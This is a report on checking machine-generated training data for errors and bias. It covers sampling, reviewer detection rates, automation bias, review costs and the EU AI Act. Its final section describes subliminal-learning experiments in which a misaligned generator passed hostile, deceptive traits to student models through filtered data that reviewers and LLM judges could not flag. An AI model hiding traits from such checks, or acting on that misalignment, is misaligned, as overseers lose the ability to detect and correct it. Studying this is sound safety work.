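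Some teams sample small categories more heavily. For *LentEx* (2026), a system that infers unstated information from text, reviewers read 20 generated examples from each domain, 2,000 in all, and judged 91.5% of the labels correct. For *Soro* (2026), a model for the Tajik language, reviewers instead sampled school subjects and other topics in proportion to their size. Proportional sampling gives a fair picture of the whole dataset but a poor one of its smallest categories.

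### Faults that no single example shows

Suppose 95% of the nurses in a dataset are women. The proportion is wrong, but each woman's biography is fine on its own, because plenty of nurses are women. A reviewer who reads 20 of these biographies without counting may therefore approve them all.

If the reviewer does count, 20 biographies are enough to detect a large skew. If half the nurses in a dataset were women, a random sample of 20 nurses would include 19 or more women only about once in 50,000 tries. Smaller skews require much larger samples. Measuring a share near 50% to within 5 points takes nearly 400 biographies, which are better counted by software.

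Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) encountered this problem in *PersonaFactory* when they generated profiles of imaginary chatbot users. In early versions, the most common occupations for Swiss people were watchmaker and software engineer, and people from Eastern Europe and Asia often worked in farming. The researchers corrected this by choosing each person's occupation independently of their region. They also had a language model judge every profile, and it flagged only 0.2% for more than trivial stereotyping. But a human or machine judge that sees one profile at a time has no reason to object to a Swiss watchmaker, so it can miss stereotypes that appear only across many profiles.

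Even human review of every item can leave skews in a dataset. Raters read every biography in SynthBio, yet Yuan and colleagues found too many Western institutions and awards in the final dataset. About 5% of the fictional people had a PhD, compared with 2% of Americans. Some faults visible in a single biography also remained, such as pronouns switching between "they" and "he" or "she". This happened especially for non-binary people, although the raters had instructions to correct it.

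Correcting individual examples can still improve the overall proportions. Yuan and colleagues had asked for equal numbers of men, women and non-binary people, but only 9% of the unedited biographies mainly used "they", compared with 23% after review.

WANLI's seeds contained equal numbers of the three kinds of sentence pair, but only 15% of the finished pairs were contradictions. Liu and colleagues also found that certain words, such as "second", tended to appear with particular labels for no obvious reason. A student model could learn this shortcut, but nobody would spot it by reading one pair at a time. They also warn that the reviewers may have missed subtle social biases.

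A narrowed range of views is just as hard to see in a single example. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared people's survey answers with those of a model answering as respondents. The model's answers were fairly accurate on average but varied less than people's, and the relationships between variables were often quite different. Generated biographies could have the same fault, although these answers were substitutes for survey data rather than training data.

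Reviewers should also tally their verdicts by group. For *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), native speakers read 317 generated claims in four languages and rated about 85% of them good. The rate was 87% to 91% for English, Chinese and Spanish but 66% for Hindi. Part of this gap came from a minor quirk of wording in 13% of the Hindi claims, which the researchers later decided to accept. Counting those claims as good would raise the Hindi rate to about 79%. With only 49 Hindi claims, the rest of the gap could be due to chance.

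### How much do people read in practice?

Many projects report no human review. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 59 biomedical studies and found that 44% included human assessment. Review can also be careless. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) studied 591 papers that introduced text datasets of all kinds. It judged the quality management subpar in 30% of them and found that mistakes in computing error rates were common.

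*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) is an early and influential example of reviewing a sample. The researchers had GPT-3 write instructions and answers based on 175 examples written by people. One of them then read 200 of the 52,445 instructions, each with one sample input and answer. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the instruction, input and answer were all valid in only 54%. The researchers trained GPT-3 on the data anyway, and it became much better at following instructions. The reviewer assessed only correctness, so the review would not have recorded a stereotype.

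ToxiGen labels a statement toxic if its prompt contained hateful examples, but human reviewers often disagreed with that label. When Hartvigsen and colleagues tested 250 statements, people judged toxic 68% of those that the ordinary method generated from hateful prompts. The figure was only 40% for a second method, designed to produce statements that fool a toxicity classifier. The ordinary method produced about 95% of the dataset, so reviewers would disagree with perhaps a third of the "toxic" labels.

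More recent datasets can be too large to read in full. For *UPDESH*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) assembled 9.5 million examples in English and 13 Indian languages, and considered it infeasible to check them all by hand. Software removed text that was repetitive or in the wrong language. Native speakers then read 2,000 examples in five of the languages. Only 27 of about 10,000 ratings were 0 on a scale from 0 to 2, which Chitale and colleagues take as evidence of high quality. But this figure leaves out how many ratings were 1, and the sample did not cover eight of the Indian languages. It also excluded the translated reasoning problems, about three-quarters of the dataset, which were checked automatically instead.

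| Dataset | Generated examples | Read by people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthBio | 8,304 | All | 100% |
| WANLI | 118,724 | All, by two people each | 100% |
| Self-Instruct | 52,445 | 200 | 0.4% |
| ToxiGen, main check | 274,186 | 792 | 0.3% |
| Soro | 40,000 | Several hundred | About 1% |
| UPDESH | 9.5 million | 2,000 | 0.02% |

Hartvigsen and colleagues also ran a larger evaluation of about 10,000 statements, which would be nearly 4% of ToxiGen. For Soro, native speakers corrected or removed the faulty examples they found. This cleaned the sample, but the other 99% or so would improve only if the team also changed how it generated examples.

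Samples of about 100 are common in recent work. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which covers language tutoring in African languages, describes 100 examples per language as a "practical compromise" between effort and confidence. For *Agent-R²* (2026), reviewers read 100 generated office tasks and found that 86 fully matched their intended workflow. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

Developers sometimes reserve thorough review for the small sets that matter most. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek prepared the examples that first taught its model a readable style of reasoning. Annotators rewrote the reasoning to sound more natural, and people checked every version a model produced. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), this set contained thousands of examples, while a later training stage used about 800,000. For 600,000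 of those, the developers kept only responses with correct answers, a filter that does not check how the text portrays people.

For a safety filter, NVIDIA also had in-house annotators label each combination of a prompt, an image and a generated response (*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, 2026). Some of the prompts and image captions were also generated, and annotators often couldn't find an image to match the caption and had to use another.

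When a model has filtered the data, people still need to read some of what it accepted. For *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), native speakers reviewed translated test questions, reading every one that the automatic judge had failed and a random 20% of those it had passed. They found that 27% of the passes they read were not valid.

Other teams have replaced the human readers with models. *WildSci* (2026) presents a set of generated science questions and checks samples of 500 answers by having two of Google's Gemini models answer the same questions. On the more reliable part of the dataset, the two models agreed with the existing answers 95% and 96% of the time. This is useful evidence, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

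## How often do reviewers notice the problems in front of them?

Reviewers notice most simple errors but miss many that take some understanding to recognise, and they often do worse when a machine has already given them a wrong answer. In one large experiment, people caught about four in five simple errors but fewer than one in three of those that broke a rule they had to understand. The earlier examples are based on the assumption that a reviewer flags 60% of the stereotyped biographies they read, which may be too high for subtle stereotypes.

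Few experiments measure how often people flag social bias in generated text. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as checking figures, labelling conversations and marking schoolwork.

### Simple mistakes and broken rules

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value above it for a particular year and type of emissions, and marked each value correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

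| Type of error | Share caught | Chance of exposing a 0.5% fault by reading 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% | 56% |
| Number from the wrong year or type of emissions | About 77% | 54% |
| Number that breaks the rules for a valid figure | 31% | 27% |

The last column uses the coverage example from the previous section. A reviewer who never misses anything has a 63% chance of finding the fault after reading 200 examples. A reviewer with a 31% detection rate would have to read about 645 to have the same chance.

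Some faults in our team's biographies, such as "he" turning into "she" halfway through, resemble the misspelt numbers because anyone who reads carefully can see them. A stereotype is probably closer to the third type, because the reviewer has to compare the text with an idea of what counts as one. It may be even harder to notice, since the crowdworkers had the rules on every screen and each value had a right answer. Their task was factual, so its detection rates are only a rough guide to how often people notice bias.

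Reviewers also reject good examples. One table, from BlackBerry, had the right value, but only 21% of people handled it correctly. The rest evidently didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

False alarms like these matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose 40 of our team's 1,000 biographies contain a stereotype, and reviewers who read all of them flag 60% of those 40 and 10% of the other 960. They will flag 24 stereotyped biographies and 96 harmless ones, so four out of five flags will be wrong. If the wrongly flagged biographies are mostly about one group, discarding everything flagged would create a new bias, as some automatic filters do.

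The experiment was also easier than ordinary review in some ways. It lasted only ten screens, and four of the seven values that counted towards the results were wrong. Someone reading a dataset with a 0.5% fault rate would find one faulty example in 200, and might stop looking closely long before that. Beck and colleagues did not test long sessions. They also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so they could not tell how many of the missed errors people would have missed anyway.

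### Effort, rewards and attitudes

Beck and colleagues varied the task to see what would make people more careful. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. This group flagged fewer values, so it missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Its overall accuracy was therefore no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others).

Whether this is a good trade depends on the team's goal. If it is looking for a rare but serious fault, missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them. In SynthBio, the set of fictional biographies from the previous section, the same raters did both, which may have discouraged them from finding faults that took work to repair.

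A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was small or because people were already doing their best. People were about as likely to catch later errors whether the first three values they saw were all wrong or all right.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical participants missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. This correlation does not show that making people more sceptical would improve their reviews. Still, it is a reason for our team not to leave all the reviewing to the people who built the generator, since they probably think well of it.

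### When the machine answers first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Reviewers of generated data are exposed to both, because each biography comes with the generator's label and sometimes a score from an LLM judge.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far such suggestions change people's labels. The final paper reports 350 crowdworkers and about 7,000 annotations, but the figures below come from the preprint, which reports 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, people read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked alone, while others saw themes GPT-4 had suggested.

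| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score against the majority's labels (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its higher score came entirely from the change in the human labels. A team that tested GPT-4 against the second set of human labels would think it much better at the task than a team that tested it against labels from people working independently.

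The suggestions did not save time, although people spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions made people more confident, and people still adopted them when told that they came from an AI.

Some of the new labels may have been improvements, because a suggestion can remind people of a theme they overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues had no correct labels to check against, because the themes are partly a matter of interpretation. But the change was large enough to alter what someone would conclude from the data. When people worked alone, they applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive for vaccination, but they applied it to 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions.

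Schroeder and colleagues also compared GPT-4's labels with those of Llama 3.1 70B. The two models agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with people working alone (0.47 and 0.44). So a second model can appear to confirm the first one's labels when people would have chosen different ones.

An AI's suggestions can also pass its racial bias on to reviewers. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an earlier study of hiring in which people chose equally from each racial group when they worked alone. When they saw recommendations from a racially biased AI, they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. If a generator labels women's applications "reject" too often, a reviewer who sees those labels first may well approve many of the rejections.

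### Why agreement can mislead

Teams often treat agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality. This makes sense if the reviewers judged independently, but if they all saw the same suggestion, they may agree because they all followed it.

Suppose 20 of 100 biographies contain a stereotype. Working alone, each reviewer flags 60% of those 20 and 10% of the other 80. Now suppose reviewers first see the verdicts of an LLM judge, which has flagged ten of the 20 stereotyped biographies and ten of the other 80. Each reviewer accepts the judge's verdict on 90% of the biographies, whether it is right or wrong.

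| | Working alone | After seeing the judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped biographies flagged | 60% | 50% |
| Harmless biographies flagged | 10% | 20% |
| Agreement between two reviewers (kappa) | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The reviewers now catch fewer stereotypes and raise twice as many false alarms, but their kappa has more than doubled. A team that reported only the kappa would think its review had improved. These rates are invented, but Schroeder and colleagues saw the same kind of rise in agreement. They warn that agreement is a good sign only if the team has reason to believe the model's suggestions are better than people's own judgements.

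Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same verdict. In this example, each reviewer working alone misses 40% of the stereotyped biographies, so three reviewers would all miss the same biography only about 6% of the time. When they see the judge's verdict first, that rises to about 36%, and most of the biographies they all miss are ones the judge missed too.

### Who is reading?

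What counts as offensive or stereotyped depends partly on the reader. Sap and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. More conservative people showed the same pattern. When checking training data for bias, reviewers like these would let through some anti-Black text and discard some harmless text in African American English.

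People may also miss a bias they share. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed the algorithm more readily when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Reviewers may miss a stereotyped biography in the same way, because it describes what they expected.

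Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* is closer to our team's problem. In its three experiments, 769 people looked at photographs used to train a system that recognises emotions. In some versions, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. When asked whether the system treated all racial groups equally, most people reported no bias. They were more likely to notice a problem when they saw the system misread Black people's expressions.

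For the third experiment, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. The Black participants were more likely to notice the bias, mainly when the unhappy faces were Black.

These participants could see several photographs together, so the problem was not just that they had to judge each example on its own. But they were members of the public looking at faces, not trained reviewers reading text. They were also asked how the system treated people, so some may have noticed the pattern in the photographs without realising that it would affect the system. A more direct question, such as "Which group is missing from the happy faces?", might have had better results.

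Our team should therefore include reviewers from the groups its biographies describe, and be careful about how it combines their answers. Suppose one in five reviewers recognises a particular stereotype about male nurses, and three reviewers chosen at random read each biography that contains it. At least one will recognise the stereotype in 49% of cases, but at least two will in only 10%, so a majority vote would discard most of their flags. The team could instead read every biography that even one reviewer flags, together with the reviewer's reason.

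Reviewers from the same group don't always agree. The three native speakers of African American Language in Deas and colleagues' study agreed about dialect but not about which texts were harmful. Reviewers sometimes disagree because the team hasn't defined the problem clearly, and sometimes because they hold different opinions that more instructions won't change.

### Do experts do better?

Experts should be better at finding errors that others miss for lack of knowledge. An accountant who specialises in emissions would probably have understood the BlackBerry table. But knowing the subject does not necessarily stop people from deferring to a machine.

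In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the proper grade was easy to work out. For some teachers it was 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that an AI had.

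A teacher who left the grade alone would be 3 points off. When the grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if it supposedly came from a colleague, and by about 0.3 points more (22%) if it supposedly came from an AI. When the grade was too lenient, their grades were off by nearly 2 points, and the supposed source made no clear difference.

So the teachers left much of the error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it, and the AI label made this worse only for harsh grades. The label's effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. A company might choose people like these to review AI output.

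If the same pattern holds for training data, reviewers may be slow to restore examples that an automatic filter wrongly rejected. That would matter most for groups whose writing filters already remove too often. A team can guard against this by mixing rejected and accepted texts and hiding the filter's decisions from reviewers.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The most obvious defence against anchoring is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness testimony about three crimes and rated the probability that the defendant was guilty as low, medium or high. The AI's assessment of the third case was always wrong. Of those who judged this case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards.

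However, most of this advantage disappeared when the group that judged first saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change it. At that step, 43% of them were right, compared with 34% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, judging first again produced better initial judgements. But after seeing the AI's answers, about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right.

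People rarely accepted the wrong answer completely. In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 did so when they could see the AI's answer, while nearly half chose "medium". The AI seems mostly to have made people unsure, although *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites this study as evidence of "blind agreement". The same could happen in a review of biographies if reviewers can mark them "ambiguous". A sudden rise in "ambiguous" ratings after the team introduces an LLM judge would be a warning sign.

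Other experiments are more encouraging. In one described by Agudo and colleagues, people estimated the risk that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. Final estimates were more accurate from people who made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's than from people who saw the algorithm's first or not at all. In another, on the carbohydrates in meals, people who answered before seeing a wrong suggestion did better than those who saw it first.

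Correct advice can also help. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, the AI assessed two cases correctly. Of the people who saw its assessments before judging, 63% got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged alone. The second experiment, which had more cases and a finer scale, showed no such difference. Hiding the machine's answer could therefore make reviewers less accurate, depending on how often the machine is right.

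A practical compromise is to record the first judgement permanently and use the machine only to find disagreements. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a multilingual project that did roughly this. Annotators labelled what a text revealed about its speaker, and saw the model's labels only after giving their own. An expert then reviewed examples where the annotators and the model disagreed. In several cases the model was right. For example, it labelled the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as evidence that the speaker was vegetarian, and the annotators had not.

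The method cannot find faults that the annotator and the model both miss, because there is no disagreement to review. Our team would still need to read some of the biographies that both approved.

### Warnings, criteria and planted errors

Warning reviewers that the machine makes mistakes seems to help a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 students sort pictures of tissue samples by the colour of most of their cells. An AI gave them advice that was always wrong for one mix of colours. Students who had read that 20% of the advice was wrong made fewer errors on those samples than students who had read nothing about its accuracy, but the difference was clear only in the second half of the assisted task.

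On average, the students without a warning estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, but they still followed too much of its bad advice. In a later experiment, people who were warned and given the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

Reviewers can also decide what to look for before they read. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* recommends that experts list the pieces of information that matter and let a model search the text for them. It points out that people who have to give a complex text a single score often interpret the instructions differently, and that their standards change as they go. For our team, "Does the biography explain the nurse's success by her warmth?" would be easier to answer consistently than "Is this biography biased?" Reviewers also need room to report anything the list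 leaves out.

Beck and colleagues suggest planting errors throughout a task to see whether people catch them. Our team could write 40 stereotyped biographies, mix them in with the generated ones and count how many the reviewers flag. If they flag 24, their detection rate is about 60%, with a margin of error of 15 percentage points. We would need to remove the planted biographies before training.

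The team can also use the planted biographies to estimate how many stereotypes reviewers missed in the generated ones. If reviewers flag 60% of the planted stereotypes and correctly flag 12 of the generated biographies, about 20 of the generated biographies they read probably contain a stereotype. This works only if the planted stereotypes are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are more obvious, the team will overestimate the share its reviewers catch and so underestimate how many they missed.

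## What does each check cost?

Having crowdworkers read 100,000 generated examples once costs about $37,000, and having experts do it costs well over $100,000. An LLM judge costs between $5 and $2,400 for the same examples, depending on the model and how much it writes. Counting words and groups costs almost nothing, but a fairness metric that needs real people's data and correct answers can cost as much as human review.

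For these estimates, we assume that our team has expanded its dataset to 100,000 biographies of about 150 words (200 tokens) each. Several also depend on guesses about reading time and detection rates, so the proportions matter more than the exact figures.

### Paying people to read everything

Beck and colleagues paid crowdworkers £1.95 for a task of ten tables, including a tutorial, and the workers spent about 55 seconds on each table. At those rates, reading our team's biographies once would cost £19,500 and take about 1,500 hours, or 38 weeks for one person working full-time. Judging a biography may take more or less time than checking a figure in a table.

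The recruitment platform also charges a fee, which Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists as about 43% of workers' pay for companies and 33% for universities and non-profits. Prolific recommends paying workers at least £9 or $12 an hour. At that exchange rate, a company would pay about $37,000 for one reading and $111,000 for three.

Longer sessions would cost less. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest. If reviewers worked at the faster pace for £9 an hour, their pay would be £12,000 instead of £19,500. But people's judgements can change during a long session. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes a study in which people became slightly less likely to label statements hateful or offensive as they worked through the task.

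Experts' rates vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job advertisements, gives a median of $90 an hour for AI safety testing in early December 2026, counting only jobs open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, the median was $24 on one platform and $300 on another. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and grade models, claimed an average of $86 an hour in January, according to Fortune (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) puts the October average at $110.

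At $90 an hour and 55 seconds per biography, having an expert read every biography once would cost $137,500, plus any platform fees. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Having them read all the biographies would cost about $611,000. At that price, a team would probably ask them only to write the reviewers' guidelines and judge the difficult cases.

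### Paying a model to read everything

Suppose the team gives an LLM judge 500 tokens of instructions with each biography, and the judge replies with a verdict and a short reason, 50 tokens in all. That makes 70 million tokens of input and 5 million of output. Anthropic's *Pricing* offers half-price rates to customers who submit requests in bulk and don't need immediate answers. At those rates, one pass would cost:

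| Judge | Short verdict | With another 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $95 | $595 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $190 | $1,190 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $380 | $2,380 |

Detailed instructions don't have to add much to the cost. Sending 5,000 tokens of guidelines with every biography would cost $4,000 at Fable 5.2's standard price, but about $100 if the model reads them from a cache, which stores text that many requests share.

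The team's time will probably cost more than the tokens. If someone earning $90 an hour spends a week writing the judge's instructions and comparing its verdicts with people's, that adds $3,600, which makes a judge poor value for small datasets. If human review doesn't need a similar week of setup, having crowdworkers read each example once is cheaper than a pass by Fable 5.2 for datasets under about 10,000 examples. For our team's original 1,000 biographies, crowdworkers would cost about $370.

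### Three bills for fairness metrics

Simple calculations on the dataset are the cheapest checks. An ordinary computer can count pronouns, names and adjectives in 100,000 short biographies in minutes, and running a small toxicity classifier doesn't take much longer, so the main cost is the analyst's time.

Group labels for the generated biographies are free if the pipeline saved them from the prompts. If not, a language model can infer them for about the price of an LLM judge pass, and having crowdworkers check 1,000 of the inferred labels would cost another $370.

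Real test data is often the largest cost. To measure the gap between men's and women's results to within 5 percentage points, a team needs about 770 real people of each sex when the rates are near 50%. Doing this separately for ten professions takes about 15,400 people. If three crowdworkers label each person's sex from a biography, the labels cost about $17,000, excluding the biographies and permission to use them.

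Correct answers can cost far more than group labels. A real biography usually mentions the person's profession, so a team testing a profession classifier gets the answer for free. Our team's job-screening model is harder to test, because someone has to decide whether each applicant is qualified. If an expert earning $90 an hour spends five minutes on each of the 15,400 applications, the review costs $115,500. The team could instead test for a single overall gap with 1,540 applications, which would cost $11,550. But it would miss any gaps that cancel out between professions.

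Training a student costs little if the dataset is small. A common approximation for the computing work is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Our 100,000 biographies contain 20 million tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter student, the size Li and colleagues used, for three passes over them takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second could do this in two hours, for $6 at a rental price of $3 an hour. The team could train eight students on different versions of the dataset for about $50.

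For pretraining data, however, training a student of the same size on 17 trillion tokens, the length of Arcee's run, would take over half a million chip-hours and cost about $1.7 million. Few teams would repeat that just to compare two filters, so most would have to test on a smaller student or a sample of the data and hope the result holds at full size.

### The cost of each fault found

A cheap check isn't good value if it finds nothing. A fairer comparison is

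cost per fault found = cost per example / (share of examples with the fault × share of those faults caught)

Suppose 500 of our team's biographies, or 0.5%, contain a fault. The crowdworkers' detection rates below come from Beck and colleagues' task with emissions figures. The rates for the expert and the judge are guesses.

| Check | Cost of one pass | Share caught | Faults found | Cost per fault found |
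|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker, obvious fault | $37,000 | 82% | 410 | $91 |
| One crowdworker, fault that takes understanding | $37,000 | 31% | 155 | $240 |
| Three crowdworkers, same fault, one flag is enough | $111,000 | 67% | 336 | $332 |
| One expert, same fault | $137,500 | 80% | 400 | $344 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 as judge, same fault | $380 | 50% | 250 | $1.50 |

If the fault were ten times rarer, every figure in the last column would be ten times higher, but the order would stay the same. The order depends on the prices and detection rates. If an expert catches 80% of faults, a single crowdworker is cheaper per fault caught as long as they catch more than about 22%. If only one crowdworker in five recognises a particular stereotype about male nurses, the expert is cheaper. The figure for three crowdworkers is right only if they don't all tend to miss the same faults.

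The judge would still be cheaper per fault than a crowdworker if it caught only one in 300 of these faults. But if it shares the generator's blind spot for some stereotype, repeated passes will keep missing faults of that kind, and human review is the cheaper way to find them, even at $240 each.

False alarms also add to the cost. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless biographies, it produces about 5,000 false alarms along with 250 correct flags. Having crowdworkers read every flagged biography would cost about $1,900, five times as much as the judge. The cost per fault would rise to about $9, even if the crowdworkers confirmed every correct flag.

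Finding a fault once is much cheaper than finding every instance of it. To have a 95% chance of at least one correct flag, a reviewer has to read about

3 / (share of examples with the fault × share of those faults caught)

randomly chosen examples. For the fault that crowdworkers catch 31% of the time, that is about 1,900 biographies, which would cost around $720. Our team could then correct its prompt and start again. Generating all 100,000 biographies with Fable 5.2 would cost about $600 at the half-price rate, assuming 500-token prompts, while one full reading by crowdworkers costs 60 times as much and leaves most of these faults in place.

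The formula doesn't apply to a skew across the whole dataset, such as a shortage of male nurses. A word count will show this at almost no cost, and paying a crowdworker to tally the men and women in 20 nurses' biographies costs about $7. Human review is expensive mainly when the fault is rare or the skew is small.

### What EU law requires, and what it allows

The European Union will legally require developers of some AI systems to check their data. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers data for high-risk systems, which include tools that score or rank job applicants, such as our team's screening model. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers must examine training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and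 reduce those biases.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. Where relevant, the data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. The article makes no exception for machine-generated data. It specifically mentions biases that arise when a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which could apply to a model trained on its own writing. But it doesn't specify a fairness metric, a threshold or how many examples a person must read, so our team can't get a budget figure from it.

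These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. There are now two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and education.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

*Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), published by the law firm CMS and promoted by Microsoft, explains that the technical standards weren't ready and that some countries had not appointed the bodies that will assess compliance. For most systems already on the market by the relevant date, the duties will apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

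Checking for bias can raise a legal problem, because the team may need to know people's race, religion, health or sexual orientation. EU data protection law generally forbids processing these "special categories" of data without a specific legal basis. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing men with women is simpler. Wholly invented people have no personal data to protect, so the problem mostly concerns real test data and any real biographies used as seeds.

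The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. The amendment doesn't oblige these additional groups to look for bias. The permission already applies, so developers can use it to prepare before their duties begin.

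The conditions are strict. Processing must be strictly necessary, and the team must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- limit reuse of the data, and protect it with measures such as replacing names with codes;
- control and document who has access;
- keep other parties from receiving or accessing it;
- delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
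- record why it needed the data.

Our team would therefore have to explain why it can't test its student model on generated applicants. It has a good argument, since a test written by a similar model may share the student's biases. The rule about other parties could cost more. Read literally, it stops the team from sending real applicants' ethnicity or health records to a crowdworking platform or another company's LLM judge, which are the cheapest options for reviewing data. The team may have to label and analyse that data itself.

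## Which problems have passed filters and reviewers unseen?

Some problems have passed every check that researchers ran on the data and appeared only in the model trained on it. The clearest example is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of the model that generated its training data, even though the data never mentions that trait. In another experiment, machine-written peer reviews passed a filter, but training on them still made the student rate papers more uniformly. An older study found that human feedback reduced open racial stereotypes in language models but left a prejudice against a dialect.

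### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only replies containing nothing but numbers in the right format, then trained a fresh copy of the model, with no instruction about owls, on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Copies trained on numbers from a model with no favourite animal showed no such change.

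The researchers repeated the experiment with a more dangerous trait, misalignment, which is behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, training that also makes a model hostile or deceptive on other subjects. Student models trained on its solutions to school maths problems sometimes recommended murder or endorsed the elimination of humanity.

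| Generated data | What the filter required | Change in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from an owl-loving generator | Numbers only | Named the owl over 60% of the time, up from 12% |
| Python code from an owl-loving generator | No "owl", and no subtle reference that GPT-4.1 could find | Named the owl far more often |
| Numbers from a misaligned generator | Numbers only, without 34 that have bad associations, such as 666 | Almost 10% of answers misaligned, up from 0% |
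| Maths solutions from a misaligned generator | A correct answer, and a score of at least 78 out of 100 from GPT-4.1 as a judge of misalignment | About 8% of answers misaligned, up from about 0% |

Cloud and colleagues also looked for anything the filters might have missed. They read the most frequent outputs, had an LLM judge classify the data, and put the examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the preference. None of these checks reliably found the trait, even though the researchers knew what they were looking for. They detected it only when they trained a student and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

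Reading more of the data wouldn't have helped. No single list of numbers is clearly faulty, so a reviewer's detection rate here is close to zero.

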